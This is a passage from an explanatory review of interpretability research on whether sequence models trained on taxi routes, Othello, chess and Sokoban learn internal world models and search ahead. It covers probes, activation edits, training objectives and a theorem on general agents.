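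The other two networks showed no such jump. Their accuracy recovered gradually as the researchers moved the removal to later layers, and they depended on the directions throughout the network. Baumgartner and colleagues infer that these networks recompute positions from the path rather than build a map that can replace it. The shortest-path network also represented places in the top half of the grid almost identically to their mirror images in the bottom half, probably because its training walks were symmetric.

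The hybrid is the most informative case. It learned to handle random walks as input, with over 97 per cent accuracy on walks of the trained lengths, but it still depended on directions, as its parent did. Exploratory data in the input was evidently not enough to change the method. However, the hybrid's loss covered only the shortest path, so it never had to predict the random walks. It also started from the parent's weights and trained at a tenth of the parent's learning rate, so it may have stayed close to a method that already worked. Training a network from scratch to predict both the walk and the path would help separate these explanations.

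On five-by-five grids, the random-walk network predicted a valid next step 98.3 per cent of the time. The hybrid found 42.2 per cent of shortest paths on grids of that size, but only 17.4 per cent on six-by-six grids. For paths from one edge of a five-by-five grid to the opposite edge, the hybrid found 78 per cent and the shortest-path network found 3.6 per cent.

These scores come from different tasks. Producing one valid step is easier than producing a whole path, although at 98.3 per cent accuracy per step, four consecutive steps would all be valid about 93 per cent of the time if errors were independent. Finding a shortest path also requires planning, which the random-walk network never had to do. Comparing the hybrid with its parent is fairer, and suggests that more varied input helped the network generalise even without a change of method.

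### Boards with the same legal moves

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues developed a different test of what a model treats as the same state, based on how a trained model learns something new from a few examples. For Othello, they gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the model further on 100 openings with these labels. They then recorded the labels it gave to other openings, and repeated the process with 100 different sets of labels.

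Let *m*(*s*) be the label that the model gives to an opening *s* after this training. If the model learns in terms of boards, *m*(*s*) should equal *m*(*s*′) whenever *s* and *s*′ lead to the same board, and the labels should often differ when the boards do. The researchers scored the model on each requirement separately, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than an uninformative model.

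A transformer that made legal moves 99.9 per cent of the time scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. Its score for telling boards apart was 0.46 when the boards had the same legal moves and 0.63 when they had different ones. The other four designs, which included recurrent networks, showed the same pattern. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the models group boards by their legal next moves, the distinction that next-token training rewards most directly.

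The best reply comes from the study's own results. The researchers also trained models on larger sets of examples to answer questions about the whole board. They compared models that had first learned to predict moves with models that started from random weights. The table gives the transformers' accuracy.

| Question about the board | From random weights | After learning to predict moves |
|---|---|---|
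| Which colour has more discs? | 75.4% | 95.6% |
| Does Black have more discs in the top or the bottom half? | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Does Black have more discs along the edges? | 96.7% | 99.6% |

None of these facts determines which moves are legal. If learning to predict moves had taught the model only about legal moves, it should not have helped this much. A model can therefore group boards by their legal moves and still keep the differences between them. The random-walk taxi network likewise groups intersections by their exits while keeping nearly all of them distinct.

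The scores from the small tasks are also hard to interpret. A transformer with random weights scored 0.71 for treating the same board alike and 0.84 for telling boards apart, at least as well as the trained one. The test used only 210 openings, all reorderings of the same ten moves, so many of the boards must have been very similar. A model with an accurate record of every square might reasonably give the same label to two boards that differ by one disc, but this counts against it when the labels are random.

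Models with a better balance between the scores also tended to do better on the questions about the board, so the scores are informative. But they measure which similarities a model relies on when it has few examples, and a model can contain distinctions that it doesn't rely on. In the random-walk grid network, places form a clear map by the middle layers and then cluster by their available directions in layers 11 and 12. A new task that draws mainly on the last layers might not reveal the map.

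Vafa and colleagues found a larger gap between prediction and understanding in astronomy. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, then trained it further to output the force of gravity. The formulas that best fitted its answers changed from one sample of solar systems to the next and never matched Newton's law. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) compares such a model to Kepler, who could describe orbits geometrically without the laws that explain them, and investigates why the force did not emerge. One possible reason is that the original training loss measured only errors in the predicted positions, and a network can continue an ellipse without calculating a force.

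### Training the network to predict its own next state

If next-token prediction doesn't require a summary of the past, researchers can add an objective that does. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, a small second network *g* receives the transformer's last-layer vector **h**ₜ and the next token *x*ₜ₊₁, and tries to predict the transformer's next vector:

**ĥ**ₜ₊₁ = *g*(**h**ₜ, *x*ₜ₊₁)

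The full loss is

*L* = *L*(token) + λ₁*L*(vector) + λ₂*L*(output)

*L*(vector) measures how far **ĥ**ₜ₊₁ is from the real **h**ₜ₊₁. *L*(output) measures the difference between the next-token probabilities computed from the two vectors. Training treats the real vector as a fixed target, which helps prevent the network from reducing the error by making all its vectors alike. After training, the researchers discard *g* and use the transformer as usual.

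On the invented map, this changes what the network has to record at R and U. The turn E leads from R to T and from U to V. If the vectors at R and U were the same, *g* would receive the same input and could not predict two different next vectors. The network therefore has to record the difference between R and U before that difference affects the next turn. The researchers prove that if the token and vector predictions are both perfect, **h**ₜ contains everything in the list that helps to predict the future. They argue step by step that **h**ₜ gives the probabilities of the next token, **h**ₜ and that token give the next vector, and so on to the end of the list.

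The theorem guarantees that the vector contains enough information, but it doesn't guarantee that the vector excludes other information, so two routes to the same intersection could still produce different vectors. The model also cannot learn from the objective that a street exists if no training route uses it.

The researchers tested the objective on the random-walk taxi data. All the networks had 48 layers and vectors of 384 numbers. One comparison network learned to predict several future tokens at once.

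| Training objective | Legal routes | Compression | Effective rank | Success with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 0.65 | 160.1 | 85% |
| Several future tokens | 98.1% | 0.64 | 57.7 | 95% |
| Next token and next vector | 98.7% | 0.71 | 52.7 | 95% |

The effective rank estimates how many dimensions the network's vectors really occupy. It is

exp(−Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*)

where *pᵢ* is the share of the vectors' total spread that lies along direction *i*. Vectors spread evenly over 50 directions have an effective rank of 50. The new objective reduced the rank to about a third of its value under ordinary training.

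A network can have a low rank without having a coherent state, though. The network that predicted several tokens had almost as low a rank and handled detours equally well, but its compression score was no better than with ordinary training. The new objective raised the compression score only modestly, from 0.65 to 0.71. These scores cannot be compared with the original random-walk network's 0.50, because the researchers limited test rides to destinations at most 50 moves away.

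Beckmann and colleagues compared the same two objectives and found that the networks handled detours almost equally well, but probes identified the next intersection more often in the network with the added objective. This benefit is expected because the network has to predict the result of each turn, and where a turn leads depends on the street.

An experiment on shuffling five objects suggests that part of what the network learns may end up in *g*, which researchers normally discard. Two-layer transformers trained on lists of 12 shuffles failed on lists of 36 with either objective. But the transition rule had generalised in *g*, which was right more than 95 per cent of the time when it ran by itself, updating its vector after each shuffle.

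### Two sets of rules in one network

The loss also helps to explain what a network does when its training lists come from two games, as in the mixtures of ordinary Othello and a variant that Chawla and colleagues used. When the variant flips only the outermost two trapped discs, many lists are legal in both games but lead to different boards. After such a list, the best prediction for a move *x* is

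*P*(*x*) = *P*(*g*₁)*u*₁(*x*) + *P*(*g*₂)*u*₂(*x*)

where *P*(*g*₁) and *P*(*g*₂) are the probabilities of the two games given the list, and *u*₁ and *u*₂ spread probability evenly over the legal moves in each. To predict well, the network needs information about both boards.

A model trained on both games shares most of its board representation between them, so probe directions from one game can be used to edit its board state in the other. In most layers, the two sets of directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.95. They differ most for squares whose contents are most likely to differ between the games. In the last layer, that likelihood accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in how much the directions differ. The directions for "empty" are almost identical, because a filled square stays filled in both games.

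A separate signal determines which rules the network applies. The multi-layer perceptron in layer 4 responds to squares where the two boards differ, and one attention head in layer 5 passes the result on. The researchers pushed this pathway towards one game or the other on move lists consistent with both. They then measured how much of the probability on moves legal in only one game went to ordinary Othello's moves. This share was 48 per cent before the edit, 68 per cent after a push towards ordinary Othello and 1 per cent after a push towards the variant. Pushing another head in layer 5 had no effect.

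Another variant deletes trapped discs and allows any move next to one of the player's own discs. Among 20 million random move lists from this variant, the researchers expect about 19,500 to fit ordinary Othello as well after five moves, and only about 19 after ten. On longer lists that still fit both games, probes read the ordinary board with about 99 per cent accuracy but the variant's board with only 67 per cent. The network seems to default to ordinary Othello early. Steering it towards the variant in layer 2 raised the accuracy for the variant's board to 77 per cent, while steering in layer 5 had almost no effect on the network's moves.

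Both boards follow equally from the rules. The network keeps track of both when training often rewards it for doing so, but its representation of one board deteriorates when that board would almost never be needed. Chawla and colleagues tested only equal mixtures of two games at one network size, so it is unclear how many sets of rules a network could track this way.

Changing the names of the squares matters much less. When the network was given an ordinary list of moves, applying a single rotation to its activations in any layer but the last made its predictions nearly perfect for the game with scrambled names.

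### Data, objective and size

Beckmann and colleagues consider the data the most important factor in the taxi results. The best evidence is that the noisy-shortest-path and random-walk networks have the same design and training objective, but only the random-walk network has a map that it reliably uses. However, Vafa and colleagues also used nearly three times as many tokens of random walks as of noisy shortest paths. The Othello comparison used about 140 times as many random games as championship games. The grid experiment used a million training lists for each kind of task, but it changed the objective along with the data. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the kind of data.

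Random data gave no visible advantage in chess, which allows a cleaner comparison. Balogh and Jelasity trained one network on 500,000 random games and another on 500,000 high-quality games, with the same design and objective. An opponent playing random legal moves won more often against the network trained on random games. When the networks chose among their four most likely tokens instead of always taking the top one, the opponent won 96 per cent of games against the network trained on random games and 95 per cent against the other. The familiar openings may favour the network trained on good games, as they did the Lichess network. More data helped with both kinds of game.

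The effect of the objective is less clear. Training chess networks to give equal probability to every legal continuation raised the random opponent's success rate from 15 to 91 per cent for the network trained on Stockfish games, and from 67 to 87 per cent for the one trained on 10 million random games. The objective should keep a network from confusing bad moves with illegal ones, and Balogh and Jelasity count it as an improvement despite these results. Many of the failures were the sudden ones after move 150, so the totals reflect both poor knowledge of the rules and an inability to handle long games. In the taxi task, with data and network size held constant, training the network to predict the next vector clearly improved its representation of streets, with smaller gains in behaviour.

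Model size explains the least about what a network keeps track of. The noisy-shortest-path network has about 17 times as many parameters as the one trained on plain shortest paths, but intersections are hardly any easier to decode from its representations. Among the random-walk networks, one with 88 million parameters handled detours better than the large one, though it also trained for longer. The smaller network has as many layers as the large one, and its representations of intersections work best in later layers, which suggests that depth makes up for its narrower vectors.

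A taxi network trained on as many tokens of shortest paths as of random walks would show how much of the difference between the two kinds of training comes from the amount of data. It would not explain why the random-walk taxi network fails on long rides to distant goals, or why an opponent can so easily lead the chess network trained on 10 million random games into illegal moves. Random data include every legal move in principle, but training on them rewards a distinction only as often as it matters in random play. Long rides that are still far from their goal are very rare in the taxi network's training data, and many of the chess positions that an opponent can force may be rarer still.

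## What a model needs before it can search ahead

Othello-GPT can predict which moves are legal without working out what would follow them, but a player who wants to win usually has to look ahead. *Runtime search* means generating possible moves, working out the states they lead to, evaluating those states and choosing a move, all while producing an answer. To do this, a model needs a representation of the current state, a transition rule that works on states the game has not reached, a way to score those states, and a way to choose a move by comparing the scores.

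For a search two moves deep, the value of a move *a* in state *q* is

value(*a*) = min over *b* of *v*(δ(δ(*q*, *a*), *b*))

Here *b* is the opponent's reply, δ is the transition rule and *v* is the evaluation. Taking the minimum assumes the opponent finds the reply that is worst for the player. The search chooses the move with the highest value.

### Two moves ahead on an Othello board

Suppose Black has again opened with D3, so that White can play C3, C5 or E3. Let the evaluation be the number of white discs minus the number of black ones, which is a crude guide this early in a game but easy to check. Each of White's moves flips one disc and leaves three discs on each side, so a search one move deep scores them all 0, while a search that includes Black's replies can tell them apart.

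| White's move | Black's replies | Most discs a reply flips | White and black discs after that reply | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | B3, C4, E6, F5 | 1 | 2 and 5 | −3 |
| C5 | B6, C6, D6, E6, F6 | 1 | 2 and 5 | −3 |
| E3 | F2, F3, F4, F5, F6 | 2 | 1 and 6 | −5 |

After playing E3, White holds E3, E4 and E5. Black can answer with F3, which flips E3 and E4 because they lie between F3 and Black's discs on D3 and D5. A search two moves deep therefore rejects E3. The next table shows what each step reads and writes.

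| Step | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| List White's moves | the current board | 3 moves |
| Apply the transition rule | the current board and each move | 3 new boards |
| List Black's replies | the 3 new boards | 14 replies |
| Apply the transition rule again | each new board and each reply to it | 14 more boards |
| Evaluate | the 14 final boards | 14 scores |
| Compare | the scores and the white move behind each | a choice of C3 or C5 |

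The search starts with only the current board and has to produce the other 17, keep them separate and record which move led to each. If the current board or the transition rule is wrong, the search scores positions that will not arise, so it needs a world model. The model must also compute the current board early enough for later layers to try out moves on it.

Searching ahead takes more than a usable world model. A network could represent the board and encode how every move changes it without applying that information to moves that haven't been played. It could also lack a good evaluation of positions, or compute one that doesn't affect its choice of move.

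Predicting legal moves requires only the first row of the table. Whether C3 is legal depends on the discs now on the board. The network can work out the new board after White has played C3, when that move is in the list of moves it receives.

Cao and colleagues measured how well Othello-GPT updates its internal board after a move. They compared 1,000 moves that each flip exactly one disc with other legal moves from the same positions that leave that disc alone. The probe's score for who owned the disc differed by about 14 points between the two, a very large gap. The network evidently updates its board according to whichever move it receives. An outside program could therefore search with the network by adding each candidate move to the move list, reading the resulting board with a probe and scoring it. To search by itself, the network would have to generate candidate moves internally and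 keep several future boards separate. None of the Othello experiments shows that it does this.

### Does Othello-GPT register illegal moves?

A network that follows the rules might also react to illegal moves. Cao and colleagues replaced single moves in random games with three kinds of illegal move: one to an occupied square, one to an empty square that traps no discs, and one that would be legal only for the opponent. They read the activations after the sixth of the eight layers.

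One detector was a linear probe trained on labelled moves. The other needed no labels. It measured how far the activation vector **z** travels from one move to the next,

*d*ₜ = |**z**ₜ − **z**ₜ₋₁|

and compared this step length with the usual length at the same point in legal games. Steps tend to be shorter than usual from an illegal move onwards, so the detector compares the four steps beginning at the suspect move with the four before it. The researchers scored both detectors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen illegal move gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legal one. Guessing gives 0.5.

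| Detector | Illegal moves tested | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | all kinds | 0.94 |
| Step length | all kinds | 0.68 |
| Step length | empty square, nothing trapped | 0.76 |
| Step length | occupied square | 0.60 |
| Step length in the features of the best sparse autoencoder | all kinds | 0.75 |

The probe shows that the activations distinguish legal from illegal moves quite well. Step length is a much weaker signal. The step-length threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error caught 66 per cent of illegal moves and wrongly flagged 32 per cent of legal ones. Some of the signal may also come from later moves, because the researchers kept the rest of the original game after the illegal move, and those moves no longer match the board.

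The evidence is correlational, as Cao and colleagues acknowledge. They did not edit the activations to find out whether the signal affects what the network predicts next. Even if it does, the network reacts to a violation only after receiving the illegal move, whereas a search has to test a move before anyone plays it.

### Partial models and outside help

To search ahead, a model needs to be accurate only about the states the search visits. A model trained on taxi routes that is comparing two ways around a block needs to represent only those few streets correctly, and false streets at the other end of Manhattan wouldn't affect the comparison. An incoherent map therefore doesn't rule out good local search.

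Good choices don't prove that a network searches. The taxi networks trained on shortest paths find up to 97 per cent of the best routes without a coherent map, perhaps because heading towards the goal is usually right. The random-walk network has more of the parts that search needs, since probes can read where each turn would lead and a goal signal favours some turns over others. But heading towards the goal doesn't require comparing routes, and it can lead into a dead end that a search would have avoided.

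Some of the parts needed for search can also lie outside the network. A language model can write out a line of play, with the board after each move, and read those boards back as input, so it doesn't have to fit the whole search into one pass or hold every board in its activations. Each written board is still only as accurate as the rule that produced it, unless a program checks it. If a program produces the boards instead, the network doesn't need a transition rule because the program supplies it.

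*Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies a case in which the environment supplies the transitions. A transformer explores a tree but sees only its immediate surroundings, so it has to work out from its own history which branches it has tried and when to turn back. This kind of search depends on being able to undo moves, which the rules of chess don't allow.

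A model can write out reasoning without searching ahead. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small language models (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters) to reason in text and then choose the best move in noughts and crosses. The trained models chose a best move 27 to 76 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 to 8 per cent for untrained models made to answer in the same format. But on a rotated or reflected copy of a board, the trained models picked the corresponding move only about 57 per cent of the time. A reliable search would treat the two boards alike, except perhaps when several moves are equally good. Inside the models, information about whose turn it was and how far the game had gone was prominent, while information about forks, which threaten two wins at once, stayed weak. Much larger models may behave differently.

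A transformer can also take extra steps without writing them as text. In *Thinking into the Future* (2026), the network produces several hidden vectors for later positions before it outputs the next token. In one of the paper's examples, the first empty cell of a Sudoku seems to allow 1 or 3, but a later cell can hold only 3, so the first must be 1. Training with these extra steps raised accuracy on nine-by-nine puzzles from 15 to 35 per cent.

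### What a range of goals requires

In *General agents need world models*, Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) prove that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned its environment's transition rule. They use the term "world model" only for this rule, not for a representation of the state alone.

The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent can observe fully. The agent always has at least two possible actions, the probabilities of their results never change, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent is a policy, a function that takes the history so far and a goal and returns an action. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal ψ of this kind, the agent must satisfy

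P(agent achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) · P(best possible agent achieves ψ)

where δ is its maximum failure rate.

Anyone who can give such an agent goals and watch its first actions can estimate the transition probabilities. The proof uses goals that offer a choice between two incompatible outcomes. Suppose a door opens on an unknown share of attempts. The agent can commit either to a goal it meets if the door opens at most three times in ten, or to one it meets if the door opens more often. A competent agent tends to choose the likelier outcome, so repeating the choice with different cut-offs narrows down the probability that the door opens.

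The error bound shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable and as *n* grows. For any failure rate below 1, a large enough *n* makes the error as small as one likes. But in practice, the estimates for rare transitions can be far off relative to their probabilities, so an imperfect agent may never need to learn them.

The result is the opposite for agents that pursue only goals they must meet immediately after their next action. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for all such goals whatever the transition probabilities are, so nothing about those probabilities can be inferred from its policy.

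The theorem mostly does not apply to next-move predictors. Othello-GPT receives no goal, and its training loss does not depend on the consequences of the move it predicts. Othello also violates one of the theorem's assumptions, because discs never leave the board, so a game cannot return to an earlier state. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think Othello-GPT has learned a transition rule. The result about one-step goals doesn't show that it lacks one either, because a network can learn more than its task requires.

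The taxi networks receive a goal, but *n* counts sub-goals, so a ride to one destination has *n* = 1 however many turns it takes. The theorem gives only a trivial bound for *n* = 1, so the shortest-path networks are not a counterexample to it. A network that could reliably visit any list of intersections in order would be much closer to the agent in the theorem.

The theorem also does not show how an agent stores the transition rule or whether it searches. A huge table listing the right action for every history and goal would contain the same information.

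### Look-ahead in a chess network

The clearest evidence that a transformer looks ahead comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network without the search program in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The network gives a probability to every legal move in one pass through its 15 layers. Unlike Othello-GPT, it receives the board as input, with a separate vector for each square, and it learned from the moves that a search program had favoured.

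The researchers collected about 22,500 chess puzzles that have a single winning line and that this network solves but a weaker network does not. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, a black pawn takes it, and White's rook checkmates on h4. If the network looks ahead, its choice to play the knight to g6 should depend on what it has computed about h4.

To test this, they ran the network on a slightly altered board and copied the activations for one square into the run on the original board. Copying the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), by an average of 1.88, enough to cut a probability from 50 to 13 per cent. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the square where the first move lands, had an average effect of only 0.55.

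One attention head in a late layer carries this information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Some other heads link squares according to how a particular piece, such as the knight, moves. When Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the piece making the third move from reading that move's landing square, the log odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles tested. These heads seem to help work out what a piece would do from a square it has not reached, which is part of what a transition rule does. A probe also identified the third move's landing square 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent in a network with random weights.

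These experiments followed one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined 609 positions in which the network divided its probability almost evenly between two moves. Disturbing the square of the third move in one line often made the network favour the other line, which is the expected result if the network compares the two. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh was barely readable. The network relied on different attention heads for different kinds of position, and Cruz could not determine whether it was planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

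Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied a newer Leela network. For each position, they identified the 100 internal features that most affected each of the two leading moves. On average, only 7 per cent of the features in the two sets combined appeared in both. When the network was confident, switching off features behind one move had little effect on those behind the other. The network seems to process the candidate moves largely in parallel, so much of the comparison may happen only when the final step turns their scores into probabilities.

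Look-ahead doesn't always decide the move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read a move from every layer of the network that Jenner and colleagues had studied. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle or late layer gave the winning move but the final output did not. The network still showed the signs of look-ahead in these puzzles, and a probe could read the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in puzzles the network solved.

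Most of the rejected moves began a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quieter move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that it had learned to prefer safe play. When they edited a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles.

The network has a second output that estimates the chance of winning. In 97 per cent of the puzzles, this output rated the board after the winning move higher than the board after the move the network had chosen. A program that tried both moves and compared the ratings would therefore nearly always have corrected the mistake. The network represented the board, looked ahead to some extent and evaluated positions well, but its choice of move did not follow from these abilities.

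### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto target squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that learned the game from rewards. The network sees the whole grid and runs the same three layers three times before each action. The researchers count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

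For each square, linear probes could decode whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together these predictions formed a plan, which grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels the plan first followed a direct route, then changed to a longer one that avoided an obstacle. The plans became more accurate when the agent was made to wait five steps before acting.

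To test whether the agent follows its plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the activations to mark the short route as unused and to point the agent along the long one. Edits to the last layer made the agent take the long route itself 98.8 per cent of the time and push a box along one 80.6 per cent of the time. Random edits of similar size succeeded 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of the time, respectively.

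Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found the steps of this process in the weights of a similar network, as described in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. Some weights extend a planned path by one square in the direction of the push, and this extension is a small part of a transition rule. Walls produce negative values that travel back along the path and erase it. When two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the other.

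The network never has to produce a complete future board, so a partial transition rule can be enough for search. Its method for evaluating routes is also simple. Taufeeque and colleagues found no score for route length, and the network usually picks the shorter route because that route's two ends meet first.

Like the maze networks whose internal representations of passages researchers edited, Leela and the Sokoban agents receive the full layout as input. They also learned from signals that reward good moves. These results show that training can produce look-ahead under those conditions, but Othello-GPT has to infer its board, and its training doesn't reward choosing good moves over other legal ones.

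### Strong play from a single pass

A network can play chess very well without a search program. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes transformers with up to 270 million parameters, trained on 15 billion evaluations by the chess program Stockfish to predict the value of every legal move. The largest reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

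Stockfish searches, as *Stop Regressing* (2024) points out, so the training data contain the results of a great deal of search. The network may have compressed those results into a learned evaluation that can rate a sacrifice as promising without representing the moves that follow. It may also look ahead internally, which Jenner and colleagues consider possible because the network resembles Leela in design and strength. "Without search" describes how people run the network, and a network run that way could still look ahead internally.

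A model's failures might show whether it searches ahead or relies on a learned evaluation, though its playing strength can't. A search of fixed depth should fail when the decisive consequence lies just beyond that depth, even in a familiar kind of position, whereas a learned evaluation should fail mainly in unfamiliar positions, however far ahead the consequence lies. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives a construction in which a transformer with *k* layers can look 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps ahead, or three steps with four layers and 33 with eight. If networks learn something similar, adding layers should increase the search depth by a predictable amount.

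Giving a model extra time can also help show whether it searches ahead. The Sokoban agent's plan improves while it waits, which we wouldn't expect from a fixed evaluation. This test doesn't work for a network that makes only one pass.

The most direct test would edit an imagined state and leave the current one alone. In the Othello example, White rejects E3 because Black can then flip two discs. Suppose researchers could find the network's representation of the board after E3 and change D5 on it from black to white. Every reply by Black would then flip only one disc and leave three white discs against four black ones. The value of E3 would rise from −5 to −1, above the −3 of the other two moves. A network that searches in this way should therefore switch to E3, even though a probe still reads the current board correctly. A network that scores moves directly from the current board would have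 no representation of a future board to edit.

The experiments on Leela come close to this test, but they disturb single squares and do not install a specified future position. Othello-GPT is a poor subject because its training does not reward it for representing future boards. A network that learns to win from the list of moves alone would be better, since it would have to work out the current board before it could look ahead.
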